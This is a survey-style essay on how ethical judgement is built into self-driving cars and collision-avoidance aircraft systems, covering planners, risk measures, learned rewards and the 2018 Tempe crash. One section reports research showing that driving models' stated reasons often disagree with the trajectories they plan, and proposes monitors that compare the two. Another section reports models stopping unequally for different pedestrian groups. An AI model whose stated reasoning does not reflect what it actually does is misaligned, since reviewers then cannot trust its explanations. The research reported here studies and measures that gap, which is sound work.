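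| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 150 |
| Brake hard at once | 20 |
| Slow down, then stop whatever the reading | 6 |
| Slow down, then stop only if the reading is "person" | 3.3 |

The last plan has a penalty of 1 for slowing down, about 0.8 for the stops and 1.5 for the small chance of failing to detect a person. If the second reading is "no person", the probability of a person falls from 15% to about 0.2%, low enough for the car to drive on. If that reading were right only 90% of the time, the probability would fall only to about 2%, and the car should stop whatever the reading.

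A POMDP planner can make the car slow down under uncertainty without a specific rule, because the behaviour follows from the penalties assigned to outcomes and the planner's belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to possible situations. The same reasoning can apply to places the sensors can't see into. However, the planner needs a good action for every belief it might reach, and computing exact solutions is infeasible for a busy street, so engineers use approximations.

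### A moral principle for the whole policy

Neither model contains any ethics until somebody sets the costs. Svegliato and his colleagues don't want moral requirements in the costs at all, because a small change to a cost can have large and unexpected effects on behaviour. In what they call an ethically compliant autonomous system, the task and the ethics stay separate:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

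Here π is a policy and *V* is its expected reward for a task such as arriving quickly. The moral principle ρ classifies the policy as a whole as moral or immoral. The planner picks the moral policy with the highest *V*, however much more reward an immoral one would bring.

They tried three principles, each a simplified version of a moral theory. The first requires zero probability of entering any forbidden state. The second gives each neglected duty a penalty and limits the expected total penalty over the journey. The third allows only actions that a chosen moral exemplar has taken in the same state. In their simulations, a car crossed a small city and found heavy pedestrian traffic on a road 20% of the time. It could drive at the speed limit, or 10 mph above or below it.

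Svegliato and colleagues call the loss of task reward the "price of morality". The table gives the range of this loss over three journeys, relative to a car with no moral principle.

| Moral principle | Price of morality |
|---|---|
| Never speed | 15–20% |
| Never speed, and go below the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21–28% |
| Duties, with a low tolerance for neglect | 16–24% |
| Duties, with a high tolerance for neglect | 7–19% |
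| Copy a cautious driver who also avoids highways, the school and the college | 30–94% |

Formally, the price is the largest loss from any starting state. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein explain in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* that an average could hide a few states where the loss is severe. Publishing the price is useful because a city council could see how a rule about schools would affect journey times before adopting it. But the comparison makes the car without a principle look better than it should, because that car drives 10 mph above the limit everywhere. About 70% of the price of the second rule in the table comes from not speeding.

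The separation also seems to help engineers avoid mistakes. Seven planning and robotics experts each programmed the same requirements in two ways. When they stated the requirements as duties with a tolerance, every policy met them and was as fast as possible. When they adjusted the rewards instead, most policies either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. Development took an average of 24 minutes with duties and 45 with rewards. The result is only suggestive because the group was small.

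The weakness of limiting neglect over a whole journey, rather than at each moment, is that the planner can choose where to use up its tolerance. In one simulation with a high tolerance, the car drove at normal speed through heavy pedestrian traffic on the first road, then drove carefully for the rest of the trip. Total neglect stayed within the limit, but most of it fell on the people on the first road. If every car in a fleet planned the same way, people on that street would bear most of the neglect each time.

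The ban on forbidden states has the opposite problem. The ban works in the simulation because the forbidden states concern the car's own speed, which the car controls. If the forbidden state were "someone is injured", no moving car could comply, and perhaps not even a parked one. Svegliato and colleagues call a system unrealizable when no policy satisfies its principle, and advise developers to reconsider the design.

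Nashed and colleagues extend the method to principles that require a model of other people. One is based on Rawls's idea of choosing without knowing one's own place. Under this principle, the car's policy must be worth about as much to the car as other road users' policies are to them in the same situation, when the planner ignores facts such as who is who. For a lane merge, they also describe a utilitarian principle that minimises everyone's total driving time. They model only motorists in this example, and warn that a duty to stay in lane can leave out cyclists, pedestrians and road workers.

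### When an average hides a disaster

A limit on expected penalties limits only an average, which can look good even if a policy occasionally leads to a disaster. In an invented example, a large delivery drone can fly over a suburb or a stadium. Over the suburb, one flight in 1,000 injures one person. Over the stadium, one flight in 100,000 comes down in the crowd and injures 80.

| Injuries per flight | Suburb | Stadium |
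|---|---|---|
| Average over all flights | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| Average over the worst 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Average over the worst 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 8 |

The stadium route has the lower average, but many people would reject it. A common reply is to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. It is one of the risk measures that Wongpiromsarn allows in rulebooks. If *X* is the harm and α is the share, then

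CVaR(X) = min over z of [ z + E(max(X − z, 0)) / α ]

where *E* is the expected value. The best *z* is the threshold at which the worst share begins, and the second term adds the average excess above it. This form is popular because an optimiser can search for the policy and the threshold together.

The choice of share matters a great deal, as the table shows. With the worst 1 in 100 flights, the stadium still looks better, because all the harm on both routes falls within that share and the measure only scales up the average. The disaster becomes apparent only with a much smaller share. But engineers have less data about smaller shares, so the figure depends more on their assumptions about crashes that have never happened.

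Over 100,000 flights, the suburb route injures 100 people and the stadium route 80, so avoiding the disaster means 20 more injuries. Someone who counts each person equally could also object to the limit on the grounds that an injury is no worse because 79 others happen at the same moment. But a mass-casualty crash can overwhelm hospitals and cause harm that the injury count leaves out. That is a good reason to include such harm in the estimate, but not enough by itself to justify ignoring the average, so it seems best to limit both the average harm and the risk of disaster.

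### Hypothetical retrospection

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson rejects the idea that one number can represent every outcome. In his procedure, hypothetical retrospection, the decision-maker imagines looking back from the end of each possible future. A choice is good if, given what was known at the time, it was not a mistake in any of those futures.

In Hansson's example, someone can either take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. A person who tosses and loses gets nothing but can still defend the choice, because an even chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple, while a person who takes the apple has to admit to passing up that chance. Hansson therefore recommends the coin toss, without requiring anyone to calculate exactly how much more the holiday is worth than the apple.

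Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into an algorithm for single actions. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extended it to whole policies in an MDP. For every possible outcome of every policy, the program creates an argument that the policy was right. An outcome of another policy then attacks this argument if the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

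1. Did this outcome violate a moral theory that the other outcome did not?
2. Was this policy expected to violate the theory more than the other policy?

The second question makes the regret justified, since bad luck alone doesn't count. If a car slows down and still injures someone, the injury is no reason to regret slowing down. The program gives each policy a score for non-acceptability:

N(π) = Σ P(h) × (number of attacks on h)

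where *h* is an outcome and *P*(h) its probability. It picks the policy with the lowest score. Stakeholders can rank the theories. A lower-ranked theory then can't attack a policy that does better than its rival on a higher-ranked one.

Suppose a car approaches a blind crossing. If it keeps its speed, it has a 1% chance of injuring someone. Slowing down reduces the chance to 0.1% but always makes the passenger late. The two theories are "avoid injury" and "be punctual".

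| Outcome | Probability | Attacks if the theories rank equally | Attacks if injury ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed, nobody injured | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed, someone injured | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Slow down, late, nobody injured | 99.9% | 2 | 0 |
| Slow down, late, someone injured | 0.1% | 2 | 0 |

With equal ranks, keeping speed scores 0.01 and slowing down scores 2, so the car keeps its speed. Each late outcome receives two attacks because both outcomes of the other policy are on time. If each outcome counted only once, slowing down would score 1 and the car would still keep its speed. The 2023 algorithm also chooses to keep speed. With injury ranked first, slowing down scores 0, so the car slows down.

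If delay and injury rank equally, the car would keep its speed even if this injured someone 99% of the time. Slowing down is certain to cause delay, which produces regret in every outcome, and the method doesn't compare the size of a delay with the size of an injury. Defenders can reply that nobody would rank the two equally, but if injury comes first, the car slows down for even the tiniest reduction in risk, as it would under a strict rulebook. Kolker and colleagues admitted a similar flaw in 2023, noting that more important goods take priority however unlikely they are.

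One solution is to use a single theory that assigns numerical values to both concerns. If an injury counts as −1,000 and a delay as −1, keeping speed has an expected value of −10 and slowing down −2, so the car slows down. It would not slow down for a tiny reduction in risk. This works well, but it brings back the exchange rate between goods that Hansson wanted to avoid. Kolker and colleagues concede that expected utility has a role.

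A better option in the 2025 planner is to treat lateness as an ordinary cost with a budget. The planner discards every policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget, then picks the most acceptable of the rest, using cost only to break ties. The car would slow down at the crossing as long as the delay fits the budget. But if it doesn't fit, the planner discards the safer policy regardless of the injuries it would prevent.

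Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a standard puzzle. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before the next delivery, while his neighbour Carla has some that she may need herself. With equal weight on both lives, the planner has Hal steal the insulin, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. An absolute rule against stealing raises the score to 0.237 but doesn't change the choice. If Carla's life ranks first, the planner has Hal stay at home because it then permits no added risk to her.

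Each run took less than a tenth of a second, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. The number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. Its strongest feature is that investigators could rerun its arguments after an accident and see which ones justified the choice.

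The 2025 model also assumes that the current state is known, so it covers uncertainty about what will happen next but not about what the sensors have detected. An engineer could include the chance of a hidden pedestrian in the 1% at the crossing, but the planner has no probability estimate of the current state to update when a noisy reading arrives, so it cannot calculate the benefit of getting a better look. Svegliato and colleagues make the same assumption in their tests, although they say a POMDP could replace the MDP.

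### ACAS X

Aviation already uses a planner that acts on beliefs. ACAS X is a family of systems that prevent mid-air collisions in the last minute before impact. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how it grew out of problems with TCAS, an older system that large airliners must carry. TCAS applies many if-then rules to straight-line predictions. As traffic increased, it gave too many unnecessary alerts, and engineers found it hard to predict the effect of changing any one rule. This experience counts against using hand-written rules when many of them interact.

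The designers of ACAS X replaced the rules with a table of penalties. They modelled an encounter as an MDP whose state includes the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advice and the time left before a possible collision. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. A collision carries a very high penalty, while alerting the pilot and strengthening or reversing earlier advice carry much smaller ones. A computer works backwards from the moment of collision and stores the expected total penalty for every action in every state.

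In flight, the tracking software produces a belief, and ACAS X averages the stored costs over it. The figures in this example are invented:

| Action | Cost if the other aircraft is above | Cost if it is below | Average at 60% above | Average at 80% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 100 | 5 | 62 | 81 |
| Descend | 5 | 100 | 43 | 24 |
| No alert yet | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The system waits at 60% but alerts the pilot to descend at 80%. Katz and colleagues describe similar behaviour when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. The system delays its alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher, because a wrong early alert could cause the collision it was meant to prevent.

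This shortcut, known as QMDP, makes the calculation fast enough for an aircraft's computer, but it assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next step whatever the aircraft does. ACAS X can therefore wait for better information, but it does not account for the benefit of moving to get it. A car using the same method would not edge sideways to see past a parked van.

The penalties in ACAS X reflect a moral judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one collision. Too many alarms are dangerous because pilots may stop trusting the system. When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS X compares how each action would turn out against each aircraft and picks the action whose worst result is least bad. This resembles Leben's maximin rule, and it can lead to no manoeuvre at all when an aircraft is between two others that are equally close.

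*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) gives simulated results for a development version of ACAS Xa, the replacement for TCAS on airliners. It reports near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, for three sets of encounters. The largest set appears below.

| Measure | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 75 million | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
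| Alerts | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversed advice | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

In the other two sets, near collisions fell by about 20% and 54%. The fall in both near collisions and alerts is strong evidence for this way of planning, because changing only the balance between safety and false alarms would have improved one figure and worsened the other. The test pilots also flew 279 scripted encounters, and a nine-month trial on ordinary flights across the United States led to changes in the alerts and the tracking software.

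These results are for airliners. The version for small drones, ACAS sXu, also advises turns because these aircraft climb and descend less well. R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* says it also accounts for obstacles and terrain, and *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) cites a published performance standard for it. Larger drones also lag behind airliners. AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) describes staged encounters in which an autonomous Cessna Caravan used ACAS X near a California airport.

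ACAS X needs an accurate belief to give good advice. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration acknowledges in its guidance that ACAS Xa can give false advice after tracking errors. In some cases, an aircraft briefly tracks itself as a threat, so the table returns the best response to a nonexistent aircraft.

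## The case for learning ethical behaviour

ACAS X works well partly because a few numbers describe nearly everything that matters when two aircraft meet. A city street can't be described so briefly, and many engineers conclude that nobody can write enough rules for a car, so it should learn how to treat other people from examples, rewards or human judgements.

Traffic is varied. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, collected 1,000 unusual scenes over two years, including road closures, accidents, roadworks and bad weather. Rules can cover each of these, but they must also cover combinations, such as a police officer waving traffic across a solid line in fog. Each added rule can interact with the others, as happened with TCAS.

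People are also better at judging driving than at defining what makes it good. A considerate driver waits when an old man is still crossing after the lights change, and gives a wobbling cyclist more room than a steady one. Few drivers could specify how much room, but most passengers would notice if it was too little. A system can learn from such judgements without being given a formula for them.

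The practical argument is probably the strongest, because most current driving systems are already largely learned. Waymo bases its driving software, the simulator that tests it and the "critic" that evaluates it on the same large AI model. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors increasingly rely on single end-to-end systems, although even the best models still hallucinate. If most of a car's behaviour comes from training, moral requirements that play no part in the training can only correct that behaviour afterwards.

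Results on the road also favour learning. According to Tsui, up to the end of 2025 Waymo's cars had at least 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. Learning isn't the only reason, because these cars also have lidar and a separate layer of software that checks each trajectory. But a largely learned driver can be much safer than the average human driver.

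A driving system that uses machine learning can get its values from recordings of human drivers, a penalty that engineers design, people's choices between outcomes, or the general knowledge in a language model.

### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning trains a neural network to reproduce what human drivers did. The network receives the sensor data from a recorded drive and produces a trajectory. Training then adjusts the network to reduce an error such as the average distance between the planned positions and the driver's actual ones:

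error = (1/T) × Σ |planned position at t − driven position at t|

where *T* is the number of moments compared. End-to-end planners often learn this way, although *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that they can also learn from rewards or from a mixture of both.

Imitation is still competitive with more elaborate methods. *GGDriver* (2026) describes a planner trained only on human driving. On a Waymo benchmark, it scored higher than every language-based driving model in the comparison, including some that had further training with rewards. In a simulator, where each action affects what happens next, its success rate was only 45%, but its driving score was 8 points above the next best planner's.

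The method picks up customs that nobody has written down, such as how far to edge forward before joining a queue. However, the error formula does not account for why a driver did something or whom a mistake would hurt. A plan that passes a cyclist 30 centimetres too far away has the same error as one that passes 30 centimetres too close. Recordings also contain few emergencies, because good drivers mostly avoid them. As Wagner and colleagues point out, many scenes allow several good manoeuvres, but a recording shows only one.

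### EthicAR

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a human example for every situation. The software tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward for each, and gradually changes its policy to get more reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that most such systems are optimised to complete the driving task, with no explicit check that they follow traffic rules. What they learn about other people therefore depends on the reward.

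Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, add a penalty for endangering people that is separate from the main driving reward. Their system, EthicAR, chooses a sideways position, a speed and a time of up to two seconds for reaching both, and ordinary software turns these into a smooth trajectory. The main reward covers speed, progress and comfort, and adds 25 points for arriving. It deducts 15 points for leaving the road, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Because hitting a person loses no more points than leaving the road, most of the ethics has to come from the separate penalty.

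The penalty is the Munich planner's mixture of average risk, inequality and worst harm. Li and Okhrin set a limit η on its expected total over a drive, *D*, and training looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of [ J(π) − λ × (D(π) − η) ]

where *J*(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. The multiplier λ acts as a price on risk. During training, it rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

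Suppose, using invented figures, that the limit on the total penalty is 0.6. A bold policy earns a reward of 20 with a total penalty of 0.9, and a cautious one earns 17 with a penalty of 0.5. With a multiplier of 5, the bold policy scores 18.5 and the cautious one 17.5. But the bold policy exceeds the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising, and once it passes 7.5 the cautious policy scores higher.

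This means engineers don't have to guess a weight for risk, but somebody still has to choose the limit, and few members of the public could judge a limit of 0.6 on a blend of three quantities. The limit applies to the whole drive, like the limit on neglected duties that Svegliato and colleagues used, so the policy could place most of the allowed risk on one person.

EthicAR uses a type of neural network called an LSTM to combine the current scene with recent ones, because a single snapshot doesn't show whether a cyclist has been drifting towards the lane. The penalty is close to zero at most moments, so a system that learned from randomly chosen moments would rarely encounter a dangerous one. Li and Okhrin therefore made EthicAR replay a stored moment more often if the system's prediction of the reward or the penalty there was poor. If the error for the penalty is twice the error for the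 reward, the penalty gets two-thirds of the weight in choosing which moments to replay.

Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset and tested it on 75 others. They compared it with versions that lacked the memory or the extra replay, and with one that subtracted the penalty from the reward at a fixed weight. They also trained a selfish EthicAR, which counts only the risk to its own car. These are the average risks with the strictest limit, 0.6:

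| System | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk penalty | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Penalty at a fixed weight | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Limit, but no memory | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| Limit, but no extra replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical version had the lowest risk for everyone, including its own car. Li and Okhrin conclude that cooperative driving protects both the car and other road users. This is plausible, but with a looser limit of 1.0, the selfish version exposed its own car to slightly less risk (0.025 versus 0.031). The risk to others also varied by about ±0.07 in both EthicAR versions at the strictest limit, so the difference between them is much less certain than the benefit of having any penalty.

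In one test scene, a cyclist rides ahead of the car on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The three comparison systems tried to overtake through the narrow gap, while EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist. Nobody had given EthicAR a rule about cyclists or passing distances. Supporters of learning hope that systems can learn this kind of behaviour without such rules.

However, the test was easier than real driving. Li and Okhrin assume reliable perception. A neural network predicts the paths of other vehicles, but the predicted paths of pedestrians and cyclists are their true future paths from the recordings with random noise added. This has a limited effect on training, because the policy never receives the predicted paths and acts only on what it has observed so far. But the risk scores in the test rely on the same paths, so they don't reflect how wrong a real car can be about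 a pedestrian who changes her mind.

The calculation also omits some danger. EthicAR's policy receives data on only the four nearest pedestrians and cyclists, which is too few for a busy crossing. The printed formula also sets the probability of a collision to zero unless the outlines of the car and the other road user would overlap if both followed their expected paths. It therefore assigns no risk to passing a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare, even though a small wobble would cause a crash.

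### Voting on outcomes

EthicAR's values come from a formula, and critics can ask who agreed to it. An older idea is to ask the public directly. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) presents a system built from answers to the Moral Machine survey, to be used only when all technical solutions and legal rules have failed.

They described each outcome of a dilemma with 23 numbers, such as whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many of them were, for example, girls, doctors or dogs. From about 14 answers per person, the system learned a set of weights β for each of 1.3 million people:

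P(the person prefers x to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here *x* and *z* are the two outcomes, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference in their weighted scores into a probability. The system then averages everyone's weights, and in an emergency the car picks the outcome with the highest average score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in this model, this outcome wins or ties for first under most common voting rules, so designers don't have to argue about which rule to use.

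The system's averaged weights picked the same winner as a simulated election among the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures don't show whether the choices were morally right or whether the models matched real people, and 14 answers are not many to learn from. In a test with artificial voters, even 30 answers each led to the right winner only 84.3% of the time.

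Averaging can also hide disagreement. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives the example of two people who disagree about whether to sacrifice pedestrians or passengers but agree that fewer deaths are better. If they hold their views equally strongly, averaging cancels out their disagreement and the decision depends on the number of deaths. If more people hold one of the views, that view prevails every time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules on a series of such decisions, with countries as the voters, and warns that the results don't justify automating moral reasoning.

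Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their outcomes include neither probabilities nor degrees of harm. Probabilities would be easy to add because the score is a weighted sum, so a 10% chance of a death could count a tenth as much as a certain death. But the participants never judged risks, and people's answers can change when outcomes are uncertain.

### The Ethical Decision Head

Human feedback has since become a standard way to train language models, and in *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) apply it to crashes. When braking can't prevent a collision, their software takes over from the driving system and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The team wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and used a codebook to work out which action in each would injure the fewest pedestrians.

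They also showed pairs of outcomes to two raters, who picked the more ethical one. A reward model learned a score *R* from these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal and about 88% if A scores 2 points more. The driving policy then trained on a reward that weighted the learned score at 0.7 and basic safety rules at 0.3.

The policy trained on human feedback chose the action that minimised casualties in 17 of 40 test cases (42.5%). A second version, trained on the designers' reward without human feedback, peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded inaction and self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the software learned ethics "as humans live it".

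This is possible, but the experiment can't establish it. As Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, two student raters are too few to distinguish a common human attitude from individual quirks. The details also fit the explanation poorly. The policy swerved right but never left, although left was the correct answer in half of the scenarios. People who dislike swerving into someone should avoid both directions, unless swerving right more often meant sacrificing the car's own passengers. Another explanation, given in a caption in the paper, is that the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' answers.

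The two percentages are also only loosely comparable. The 90.3% peak isn't a single score on the same 40-case test, because no whole number of cases gives that percentage. More importantly, agreement with the codebook is the wrong measure of whether the software learned from people. A better test would hold back some of the raters' choices and check whether the reward model predicts them.

The scenarios also give the software exact information, including how many pedestrians stand in each of the three directions. A few lines of ordinary code could choose the direction with the fewest pedestrians and match the codebook almost every time. Learning would be useful if the car were unsure whether a shape on the left was one person or two, but the experiment doesn't cover such cases. It does show that a policy trained on human preferences can differ greatly from the moral theory its designers had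 in mind. Designers who want a particular theory should check for this.

### Language models as moral judges

A language model has learned from far more human writing about right and wrong than two raters could supply. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models agree more closely with people's answers to the Moral Machine, and that this improvement follows a regular curve. If the trend continues, engineers could approximate public opinion fairly well without building a voting system.

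*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that more capable language models increasingly give duty-based reasons when a car must choose between groups of equal size, and outcome-based reasons when the groups differ in size. This seems sensible, since counting lives can't settle a choice between equal numbers. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) is less reassuring. It found that prompting models to reason explicitly often made them more decisive but also increased their moral disagreements. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models frequently refused to answer in early tests with driverless-car dilemmas, which is a problem because a car about to crash has to act one way or another.

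These studies use written dilemmas, mostly with outcomes that are certain. A model's good answer to one is weak evidence of how that model would steer past a cyclist.

### Do the stated reasons steer the car?

Vision-language-action models take in camera images, generate text about the scene and produce a trajectory. The language component of Waymo's system also produces rationales, according to Tsui. If such text determined the trajectory, engineers could teach ethics in plain language, and investigators could read why a car failed to give way.

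Wagner and colleagues tested ten models on their unusual scenes and compared the actions each model described in its text with the trajectory it planned. The two disagreed in 50 to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. This measure is strict, because a single mismatch among four steering and acceleration actions counts as disagreement. Counted individually, 50 to 77% of the actions matched. Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 planned the best trajectories, but they matched its text completely in only 14% of scenes.

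When a model's text and trajectory disagreed, the text was usually better. Using simple software to carry out the actions in the text improved the driving scores of eight models. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and 2, whose trajectories were better than their text. Deleting the reasoning made little difference to any of the four driving models tested this way. Even when the researchers turned Alpamayo's text into nonsense, most of its trajectories remained sensible.

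Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the models' reasoning text and measured how far the trajectory moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase to allow for the effect of rewording. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory an average of 0.64 metres, compared with 3.28 metres when they blanked out the cameras. The trajectories of two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, depended more on whether there was any text than on its content.

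The team also checked whether cars went in the direction stated in their own unedited text. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155, which is close to chance. Bends in the road may explain part of Alpamayo's low figure, since a car that moves slightly left in a right-hand bend can still end up on the right.

AutoVLA's text and trajectory usually agree on direction, yet changing the meaning of the text hardly changes the trajectory, probably because both depend on the same images and route instructions. Investigators therefore can't conclude from this agreement that the stated reason caused the action.

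*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a harsher test. For the same scene, it inserted text calling for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration, and the trajectories stayed nearly identical. It found that the text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5, whereas Manalu and colleagues found a modest influence, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the test.

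*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that some models produce the text and the trajectory separately from the same visual features, partly because long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Such a model can generate a sentence about yielding to a vulnerable road user alongside a trajectory that does not yield.

Several repairs are possible. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* describes training that rewards consistency.

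The 2026 paper reports the best match between reasons and actions of any method it compares, but with about 5% more trajectory error. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares the text with the trajectory while the car is driving. Wagner and colleagues suggest letting simple software carry out the actions in the text, which forces the text and trajectory to agree but would have made the best planners worse. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that training only encourages consistency, and that guarantees still come mainly from rule-based software outside such models. A perfectly consistent car could still state a bad decision and carry it out, but reviewers could at least judge its decisions by reading them.

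### Copying human faults

A common objection to learning is that human drivers set a poor example. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites US research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. A car that imitates these drivers could learn the same habit without anyone intending it.

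Yoldas and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models treat pedestrians differently depending on how they are described. They described 3,157 scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, then changed only the description of the person. Qwen-3, a small Chinese language model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose sex wasn't mentioned, 61% of women and 10% of people described as paralysed. GPT-4o stopped almost every time, with differences of about half a percentage point between some groups.

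For models that interpret images, the researchers compared each model's decisions with its classification of the pedestrian. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it classified as having fair white skin and none it classified as having dark skin. Some differences didn't match familiar human prejudices, but they were arbitrary and no fairer. Mistral stopped slightly more often for women than for men, and LLaVA-NeXT stopped far more often for people it classified as Indian than for most other groups. The models were mostly small and worked from text or still images, so these rates don't predict how a real car would behave.

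Driverless cars on the road have also shown some human-like faults. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) mentions an illegal U-turn and reports of rolling stops, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Neither report shows that the cars learned this behaviour from people. Engineers may also choose a more assertive style, and Waymo (2026) describes simulations that test whether a car could safely have driven "more confidently instead of yielding".

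Defenders of learning reasonably reply that a company can test for a learned fault and correct it in every car at once, which nobody can do with millions of human drivers. The company could also train only on careful drivers, much as Svegliato and colleagues let a car copy a chosen moral exemplar.

Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal details from the model's input, since most models stopped more often without them. Mistral, however, stopped less often when the description left out the person's sex. Removing some details could also do harm, because a car should allow more time for a wheelchair user and expect less predictable movements from a small child.

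A penalty for risk, like EthicAR's, would help only partly. Its formula leaves out race and sex, but a pedestrian who waits safely at the kerb faces almost no risk, so unequal waiting times would add very little to the penalty. Engineers would have to measure how often the car gives way to different groups and penalise the differences directly. They could also add a rule after the learned planner that makes the car yield to anyone waiting at a marked crossing. Elsewhere, giving way is often a courtesy that no law requires, and the car's behaviour would still depend on what it had learned.

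## What each approach does when perception is wrong

A car can give way only to people it has detected. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a parked vehicle, no ranking, risk formula or training set will protect that person, so it matters how each approach behaves when perception is wrong or uncertain. Two well-documented crashes show how such errors arise and how much the outcome depends on what the software does next.

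### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its classification kept changing.

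| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's way |
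| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the software changed an object's classification, it treated the object as new and discarded the positions it had already recorded. It then had no evidence that the object was moving, so it relied on what objects of that class usually do. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were.

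Her successive positions were enough to show that something was crossing the road towards the car's lane, whether it was a person, a cyclist or a runaway shopping trolley. A planner could have kept a single track of those positions and attached probabilities to it, such as 40% vehicle, 35% unknown and 25% bicycle. The probabilities could then have changed many times a second without erasing the record of her movement.

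When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, two more design choices kept the car from braking hard. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so the system suppressed hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. After that second, it would brake at its limit of 7 metres per second squared only if braking that hard could still prevent the crash. By then it couldn't, so the car began to slow gradually and hit the woman at 39 mph.

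If the car had braked as hard as it could from the moment of the warning, and the brakes had taken full effect at once, the impact speed would have been less than 20 mph. Uber's rule treated a collision as something that either happens or doesn't, much like the reward that Veer and colleagues give for keeping a rule. A rulebook that scores collisions by energy, or a risk planner, would have made the car brake hard.

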